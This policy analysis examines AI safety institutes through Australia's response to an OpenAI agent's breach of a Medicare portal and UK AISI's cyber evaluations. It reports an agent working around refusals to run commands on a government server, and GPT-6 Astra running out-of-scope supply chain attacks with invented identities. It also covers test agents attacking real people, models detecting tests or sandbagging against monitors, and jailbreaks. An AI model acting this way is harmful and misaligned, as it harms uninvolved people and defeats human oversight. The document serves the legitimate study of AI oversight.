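In July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI in his own department and a set of national standards for AI (Gupta, 2026, *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules*). A week later, a group of ministers released a joint list of AI safety priorities. GovTechReview's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* lists each priority with the minister leading it. Most of these priorities predated the list. The government had committed to privacy reform and a digital duty of care in 2024, and the promise to regulate automated decisions in government went back to a royal commission that reported in July 2023.

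| Body | Main duties concerning AI | Gap or overlap in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Office of AI | Coordination from the prime minister's department | Unclear powers and resources |
| AI Safety Institute | Testing, monitoring and advice | No power to demand access to models |
| Department of Home Affairs | Cyber security policy and security advice to agencies | Agencies still had to carry out the advice themselves |
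| Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | Cyber intelligence and help with attacks | Relied on agencies or companies to report what they found |
| Attorney-General | Privacy reform | Consultation on the second round still pending |
| Minister for Communications | Digital duty of care | Aimed at online services |
| Services Australia and other agencies | Security of their own websites and data | No rule that brought the AI Safety Institute into an incident |

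More government bodies shared the task of coordination than any other. The National AI Plan described a National AI Centre as a hub for coordinating industry, government and communities. The AI Safety Institute was also supposed to coordinate action across government, and the Office of AI later joined them. In April 2026, the industry department had also coordinated the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), which acknowledged that AI affects every portfolio. AI developers had no duty to tell any of these bodies when their models did something dangerous.

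### How the agent got in

On 18 June 2026, early on 19 June in Canberra, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from the released documents. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

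When the website refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

Ordinary cyber security had the best chance of preventing the Medicare portal breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the portal as a dated legacy system. A Home Affairs advisory, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, had already warned agencies that frontier AI increased the risks from legacy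 systems and known vulnerabilities. Its main message, as iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reported in May, was that agencies could protect themselves without the most advanced models if they fixed their basic security.

Two years before the breach, the national audit office found that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had only "partly effective" arrangements for managing cyber incidents, according to GovTechReview's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The agency agreed to ten recommendations. The finding suggests that the agency needed work on the basics, but the audit was about managing incidents, not the statistics portal, so it does not show that anybody should have found this flaw. In October 2026, the government had to take down and urgently patch several more websites after researchers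 abroad used AI to find vulnerabilities in a popular programming language.

A better-equipped institute would probably not have stopped the agent, because OpenAI was running it internally and an institute that tests the models a company offers would never have seen it. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have seen it, but they would have struggled with the volume of material. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. By October, its search for such incidents was costing more than US$500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Australian institute's four-year budget would cover about six weeks of that search.

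With more money, the institute could have tested similar agents for a tendency to work around refusals, and warned agencies with old websites. This would have helped only if the agencies had acted on the warning faster than they did on the May advisory.

### Twelve weeks before the notice

OpenAI started its review after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It discovered the Medicare breach on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and its security team had documented the incident by the next day. OpenAI notified Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and 30 days after discovering it.

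A duty to report would have helped most during those 30 days. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the affected organisations, and had since learned to inform them even with partial information. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) compares a possible reporting duty for AI companies with existing Australian rules that give firms 72 hours to disclose an intrusion. If that deadline had applied from the day of discovery, the government would have heard almost four weeks earlier. Although the agent had apparently taken nothing sensitive, the delay mattered because a criminal or a foreign state could still have used the flaw.

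A reporting deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. Services Australia had not noticed it either, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Kwon agreed with a suggestion at the inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Of the three remedies, only better monitoring of the server could have alerted the government in June.

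### Nine days inside the government

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am on a Thursday to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia's security staff saw it on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later, and started to check the claim properly on Monday. On Tuesday 15 September, they confirmed the flaw with the help of the agency's own security testers. They told the ASD that afternoon, took the portal offline at 6 pm, and rated the incident's impact as low.

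The agency then briefed its minister's advisers on Thursday 17 September. By Friday, officials were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government did, and the agency's head of security wrote that he would seek an agreement to prevent this. A briefing for the minister that day stated that the incident had no regulatory implications. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute did not find out until Saturday, nine days after the email.

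The institute seems to have been an afterthought. That Saturday, somebody in the minister's office texted the head of security to ask whether the agency had involved the institute. He replied that it had not, because it had focused first on verifying the breach and limiting the damage. The minister's representative suggested informing the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

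This delay is better evidence of fragmentation than the long list of bodies with AI duties, but it did limited harm. Services Australia fixed the vulnerability with the ASD's help and did not need the institute for that. The institute might have helped work out why the agent had ignored a refusal and whether other agents were doing the same elsewhere. The ASD contacted OpenAI's Australian team on 16 September, but a call with the company's security team in San Francisco had to wait until the following week. An institute with established contacts at OpenAI could perhaps have asked those questions sooner. More funding alone would not have been enough, because Services Australia was not required to contact the institute.

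Albanese announced the breach while attending the United Nations General Assembly in New York, and the news reached Australia on 24 September. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent's dealings with three other Australian websites appeared to be "entirely normal". The documents released in November cast some doubt on that assurance, since one of the three websites belonged to the health institute whose non-public data the agent had tried to reach.

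At the parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Kwon said OpenAI "fell short" in its response. By then the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents. Anthropic said it had looked for unauthorised contact between its models and Australian government systems and found none. Both companies told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting.

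### The plans that followed

The breach tested the claim that existing law can adapt, but the outcome remained unresolved. Australian cybercrime law prohibits computer intrusions, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes, and a government taskforce was to examine whether anyone had committed an offence. In early November, the Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not started an investigation. Albanese did not directly answer a journalist who asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said Australia would prosecute humans for such hacking.

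The abandoned guardrails might not have helped either. Fraser describes them as applying to companies that supply or use AI in high-impact settings, whereas OpenAI's agent was taking part in an internal test. Critics who cite the breach as proof that the government should have kept its 2024 proposal would need to show that the proposal covered such tests.

The government stopped relying on existing law. On 10 November, it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident and announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that one recommendation was to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply to developers that failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm done by their models. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be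 able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

Some of these commitments are weaker than the headlines suggested. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that quotes the recommendations, shows that the review asked the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting, although Albanese presented it as a decision. The prime minister's department conducted the review with several agencies that had been involved in the response, including Services Australia and the AI Safety Institute. Because the government has not published the findings, outsiders cannot tell how critically those agencies assessed themselves.

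The institute's future role is also unsettled. Its known work so far has mainly been helping with this review, and it had only recently appointed a general manager when the safety priorities came out in July. Information Age reports that officials now say the institute will carry out independent safety assessments of AI models. But Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* lists independent evaluations among the new regulator's tasks. Unless the legislation clearly divides the work, it will create another overlap.

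Parliament's committee on AI gave more detail in its final report in late November, which does not bind the government. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises its 46 recommendations, including more money for the institute, clear reporting deadlines, and independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to developers' systems. The committee suggested that companies training their models abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of institutes.

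One of the July priorities became law that month, two years after the government committed to the idea. According to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*, online services must now take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harms or face penalties of up to 5% of global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is higher. The law covers harms from content, conduct and platform features, and it may not apply to an agent that a developer is testing internally.

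Some parts of the programme look more reactive than others. Albanese promised national AI standards in mid-July, two months before his government learned of the Medicare breach and several days before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. But Gupta's report of that promise emphasised artists' rights and data centres. The regulator, the reporting duty and the possible new offence all appeared in the government's plans after OpenAI's email. The government expects to publish the details of the standards by the end of 2026 and to introduce them in parliament in 2027. In the meantime, an AI company whose agent breaks into an Australian server can largely decide whether to tell the government.

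## What does an institute do when it tests a model, and what does that change?

Australia's institute is too new to show what testing achieves, so most of the evidence comes from its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI). By December 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems, and it publishes many of its methods and results. Its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview is a good example of the whole process. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. AISI published its findings six days later, then tested a newer version of the model.

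### Agreeing access and choosing a harm

An evaluation starts with an agreement between the institute and the developer. In Britain this agreement is voluntary, so the developer can interrupt the institute's access. They must agree on which version of the model the institute will test and which safeguards will be on. Commercial models usually run behind classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous activity. Evaluators test with the classifiers on to learn what an ordinary customer could get from the model, and with them off to learn what the model itself can do, which matters if a criminal gets past the filters or steals the model. According to AISI's *Incident Report* on a test that went wrong in July 2026, developers trust AISI to switch the classifiers off.

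The institute also has to choose a harm to test for. AISI's main areas include cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. "Could this model help an attacker?" is too vague to test, so evaluators work out how an attack would unfold and which steps a model might make easier. Ghanem (2025) described in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* how this risk modelling changed the institute's cyber tests. AISI had started by adapting public capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of data. These were too simple and unrealistic, and they made little allowance for defenders watching for intruders, so AISI began building its own simulated networks, known as cyber ranges.

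### Building the tasks and the human baselines

AISI still uses short challenges to test single skills. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, on subjects such as cryptography and attacks on websites. The cyber ranges test whether an agent can link many such skills. The Last Ones, the range AISI used for Mythos Preview, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

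Evaluators need human baselines to make sense of a model's score. The AI Security Institute reported that people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology on its question-and-answer tests. A model that answers half the biology questions correctly has therefore done better than the experts, even though its score may look mediocre.

For its narrow cyber tasks, AISI uses the baselines to calculate a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, revising its estimate of eight months from the previous November. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did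 considerably better than either trend predicted.

These estimates are less exact than they look. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have attempted those under timed conditions. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the suite could no longer measure the limit of the model's abilities.

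AISI built Inspect, a software framework for running such tests, and released it publicly in April 2024. An evaluator specifies the tasks, the tools the model may use, such as a command line, and the scoring rule. Inspect passes each task to the model, runs the tools the model requests, and continues until the model finishes or reaches a limit. It then scores and records the attempt. The evaluator can swap in another model without rewriting the tasks, which makes it easier to test several models under the same conditions. If an answer has no single correct wording, a second model can score it.

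AISI has since added dozens of ready-made evaluations, a toolkit for running agents in sandboxes, and a program for analysing transcripts of what agents did. Staff need the transcripts because a good score can mislead. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Another institute can use Inspect to repeat a British test, but the software does not make the tasks more like a real attack.

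### Getting the model's best performance

A model may do badly only because it was tested badly, so evaluators try to bring out its full ability, which they call elicitation. One of the simplest methods is to let the model work for longer, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on AISI's first two ranges and finds that performance rises by a roughly constant amount each time the computing budget is multiplied by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off.

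AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones. The model was still improving when it reached the limit, so its result is a minimum. For the time horizons, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task and uses simple supporting software. It knows that this understates what the best models can do, but the fixed limit lets it compare models from different years. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Governments should use the larger-budget results to judge how dangerous a new model is and the time horizons to judge how fast models are improving.

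A failure can be hard to interpret even when the model has a generous budget. The first version of Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to pass through first.

### How much ten runs can establish

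Models do not act the same way every time, so evaluators repeat each test. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

The success rate appears to have doubled, but ten runs leave a lot of room for luck. A 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of underlying success rates that fit a small number of trials. For k successes in n runs, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the interval is

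(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Three successes in ten attempts give 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. Six give 0.572 ± 0.260, or about 31% to 83%. The intervals overlap, so a single underlying success rate, such as 45%, could fit both results.

Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, so it helps to compare the results directly. If the two versions were equally good and finished nine of the twenty runs between them, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three runs about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). AISI would have needed about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

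| Range | Model | Runs finished | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

The newer Mythos Preview was probably better, since it also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, but the ten runs on The Last Ones don't firmly establish that. Small differences between models deserve even less attention. Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones twice in ten attempts, while AISI's May figure was three.

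The results on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, are much clearer. AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no deliberate route for the attacker to find. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Luck can't plausibly explain these results, but the range may have been easier than AISI intended, because a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines.

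### Testing conduct as well as skill

A model that is good at hacking may still hack only when someone authorises it. In September 2026, AISI reported on tests of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside the scope of a security exercise. The institute ran the tests before the model's public release, in a simulation that touched no live systems, with the cyber classifiers off. It looked particularly for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install.

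Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%. GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, GPT-6 Astra carried out complete attacks only occasionally, so the 29.2% appears to describe its conduct under vaguer instructions. Before attacking, the model often asked for permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have said no, but an employee who received such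 a reply would not normally conclude that they could attack strangers.

OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's launch announcement, which said GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Both sets of results may be correct, because the models faced different situations. But someone who read only the announcement would have thought the new model reliably stayed within its limits. OpenAI did describe outside tests with less flattering results in the system card, the longer safety document it publishes with a model. The disagreement is a good reason to have a second tester design scenarios independently.

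### Reporting, repairs and retesting

Evaluators report to the developer, which can fix flaws, and to the government, which may need to prepare for what the model can do. AISI passes its cyber findings to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on protecting their computers. Evaluators also publish some of their results.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, as the American institute was then called, found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI had received early access to the system but found the weaknesses after its launch. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought nobody could exploit the weaknesses, but further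 work produced an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI says its work with the two institutes improved security and led to the quick repair of related flaws. Because the product was already in use, CAISI helped to shorten the time users were at risk but did not prevent the risk.

After a developer fixes a weakness, the evaluators should test again with new attacks as well as the old ones, because the developer may have blocked only the examples in their report. Tests of successive models show how far safeguards have improved. AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. They took minutes to find one in an earlier model and several hours in a later one, about a 40-fold improvement, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest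 picture yet* from December 2025. They still found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies.

AISI may deserve some credit for the improvement, but developers have their own reasons to strengthen their safeguards and do a lot of testing themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that one part of the company's automated search for jailbreaks used about 200,000 hours of computing on advanced AI chips. Four private firms also attacked the safeguards. When several teams look for weaknesses at once, an outsider cannot easily tell whose work made the final product safer.

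### Have governments used the results?

There is good evidence that the British government uses AISI's findings. On the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to review any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said it was possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also used AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail the leading ones to predict that anyone would probably be able to download a model with Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. AISI reported in 2026 that the gap in its tests had narrowed from between six and ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven months. A warning with a rough date is more useful to a hospital or a bank than a general statement that AI is improving.

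The findings also reached the prime minister before he made a statement on Monday 30 November, the day before publication, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. He said in the statement that it was time to draw a clear line to keep AI under human control. He may have planned to say so anyway, particularly because an AI-aided attack had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions the week before.

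It is less clear whether organisations are safer as a result. Haigh acknowledged that none of the NCSC's advice was new and that only the urgency had changed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Companies that ignored earlier advice to fix vulnerabilities quickly may ignore this too.

The Mythos Preview evaluation was useful in a different way, as a check on a company's claims. Anthropic had described the model as so dangerous that it was starting a programme costing more than $100 million to protect the world's most important software. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. Within a week, the public had an assessment from AISI, which was not selling the model. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, found that AISI had confirmed part of Anthropic's account and supported "a middle position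 between hype and dismissal". The model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

The evaluation did not settle the argument. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports the sceptics' later point that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on several cyber tests and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. This is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence against AISI's narrower finding, because safeguards on the public model or a lack of determined attackers could also explain why there was no catastrophe. Anthropic had announced its precautions with the model, so the published evaluation did not cause them.

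### Why the outcome without an institute cannot be observed

No one can properly measure an institute's effect on harm, because that would require releasing the same model twice, once after government testing and once without it, and comparing the results. The available substitutes are poor because companies that cooperate with institutes may be more careful to begin with, and models from before and after an institute's creation differ in too many other ways. If an institute helps prevent an attack, there may also be no visible sign of it.

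OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it can be to tell what an institute's tests changed. On 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out a critical level of cyber ability, the highest in its risk framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this conclusion to internal evaluations and expert assessments. The company then tightened its controls on the model. Someone who knew only that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release might credit the institute with precautions that began with OpenAI's own tests and the attack on Hugging Face. An institute can also have an effect even if it finds nothing, because a company that knows its model will be tested may fix problems in advance.

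Both sides also have reasons to describe their cooperation as a success. The minister responsible for AISI wants to show that the money was well spent, and developers want to be seen as responsible. Better evidence would be a dated record of what the institute found, when it told the developer, what the developer changed, and whether the problem was still there in a retest. Few cases are documented in that much detail, partly because a full description of a flaw could help attackers. The published evidence supports the claim that institutes have found real weaknesses and informed official decisions, but it is not enough to estimate how many attacks they have prevented.

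### Tests and the real world

Models may recognise that they are being tested. In April 2026, AISI described running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that recognises a test might behave well only while evaluators are watching, or behave worse than usual because it thinks the victims are imaginary. AISI named this awareness as the main limitation of its September results on GPT-6 Astra.

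Models might also hide their abilities. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately perform badly in evaluations without being detected. This shows what the model can do when instructed, and OpenAI did not report that the model had done it in ordinary tests. Still, evaluators can place less trust in a reassuring result than in an alarming one, because a model can fail to break into a network on purpose but can't succeed without the skill.

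The test conditions differ from real life in ways that could make attacks easier or harder. AISI's first two ranges had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. All this may have made it easier to attack than a well-run company, though Haigh thought it might be more secure than many real business networks. The models could also have done better with a human directing them or with better supporting software. The public versions of the models have safeguards that AISI switched off, so the tests do not measure what an ordinary customer could do.

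Evaluators also have little time before a release. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after concluding that the model's cyber skills might be critical. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, on which GPT-6 Astra's typical successful run took almost two days. An institute must therefore have its tests ready before it knows what the next model will be like, and those tests may soon be too easy for new models. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. The number of evaluators also affects how much an institute can do in the weeks available.

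The model an institute tests may differ slightly from the one the developer releases. AISI concluded from a later version of Mythos Preview that a model's abilities can jump without a new release. An institute that tests only once, before launch, could miss such a change. For GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI tested a pre-release version and published its findings about two weeks after the release. OpenAI pointed out that the public version had stricter safeguards. AISI shared its results with the prime minister before publishing them, but customers and other companies had to decide how to use the model without seeing them.

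### When a test caused an incident

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

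AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to persuade a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. The agent also sent messages to real people and left instructions for other AI systems to find and follow. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

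The frequency of this behaviour is hard to estimate. The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from one of its 35 runs, which leaves nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about a fifth. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and used its accounts. According to OpenAI (2026), even GPT-5.6 Sol's run involved a login credential that another company's agent had left in public. Evaluators can treat repeated runs as separate evidence only if one run cannot affect the next. Here, one agent's decision may have led to several of the later cases.

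AISI's own mistakes contributed. It told the agents which simulated networks they could attack, but not how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That error doesn't explain every case, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The institute admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. He found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that access and the disabled classifiers.

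The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and nobody noticed it until 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving AISI's systems. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. They told OpenAI on 3 August. AISI described this as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover in a controlled evaluation. AISI learned something important about the models, but the evaluation was not well controlled, and members of the public bore some of the risk without agreeing to it.

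Private testers have had similar trouble. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, meant to run its challenges without internet access but left a connection open. A fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real site.

AISI has since introduced tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. It also planned to have METR review the incident independently. These measures should make testing safer but somewhat less realistic, since a real attacker can use the whole internet. In September, AISI used a simulated internet to study the same kind of supply chain attack with GPT-6 Astra. Nobody outside the test was at risk, but AISI could not be sure that the model had treated the simulation as real.

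The incident may also affect the access that all of this work depends on. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Some caution is justified, but if developers start to insist that their safeguards stay on, institutes will find it harder to learn what the models can do without them.

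## What mandate and legal powers does an institute need?

An institute can look only for the harms its government has assigned to it, and only in the models it can obtain. Its designers therefore have to decide how many kinds of harm it should cover and what it may do when a developer refuses to hand over a model.

### Severe risks or every kind of harm?

A narrow mandate covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control over AI systems. A broad one adds discrimination, harm to consumers and effects on jobs. Britain started with a fairly broad mandate and then narrowed it. In 2023, the government wanted its institute to test, among other things, whether models produced biased or manipulative output. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair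 of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications.

The new mandate covers more than catastrophes. Kyle included fraud and child sexual abuse, and set up a team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry. He also kept possible dangers from the models themselves. The harms he dropped were mainly those from ordinary commercial use, such as a recruitment tool that marks down women.

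One good reason to keep the mandate narrow is that only a state can run tests that draw on secret knowledge of weapons and hacking, so if its institute does not run them thoroughly, probably nobody will. Another is that skilled evaluators are scarce. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to take on some new work but warn it against overstretching its technical staff.

Testing before release also suits some harms better than others. A model that can carry out a cyberattack can do so for any customer who gets past its safeguards. Whether a model discriminates against job applicants depends much more on how an employer uses it, so a regulator who can inspect the employer's records will learn more than an institute that tests only the model. *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), similarly said that the vast majority of AI systems should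 be regulated at the point of use. Effects on work are even harder to test for, because they depend on how employers respond.

A narrow mandate can still be hard to carry out. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviewed a similarly narrow plan for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. She points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. She calls the narrow scope defensible because it covers the catastrophic risks, but also convenient for developers because it leaves out the privacy, fraud and consumer harms that drive most AI regulation.

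*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that once governments treat AI as a security threat, fewer people take part in decisions and the usual expectations of disclosure and oversight weaken. It cites the move from "safety" to "security" as one sign of this. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes British legislators as caught between preventing future catastrophe and dealing with present harm. One of its examples of present harm is a false intelligence report, produced with AI, that could have led to war. An institute working from the standard list of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control might never look for this danger, even though it is severe.

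The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, has called AISI's existing work "world-leading", according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. It is less clear who will do the work that AISI gave up. Kyle said his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce it, and through work on AI assurance, which means checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly. As he described them, neither involves testing frontier models before release.

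A narrow mandate makes sense if the government makes another body responsible for the harms it leaves out, and that body can deal with them. The institute should also have to pass on to that body any evidence of those harms that it comes across. The law could define the mandate by how severe and widespread a harm might be, and name today's main dangers only as examples. Otherwise, ministers would have to amend the law whenever a new danger appeared.

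### The access dispute of September 2026

For much of 2026, AISI got early access to the models it most needed. A minister told the House of Lords in June that it had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But the same month, the United States temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both.

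On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. Anthropic publicly said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. AISI had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Two days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested before release.

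Henry de Zoete, who heads AISI, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Mint quotes his assurance that AISI's "trusted relationships" still allowed it to test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps". Other British officials were more worried, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in the UK that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

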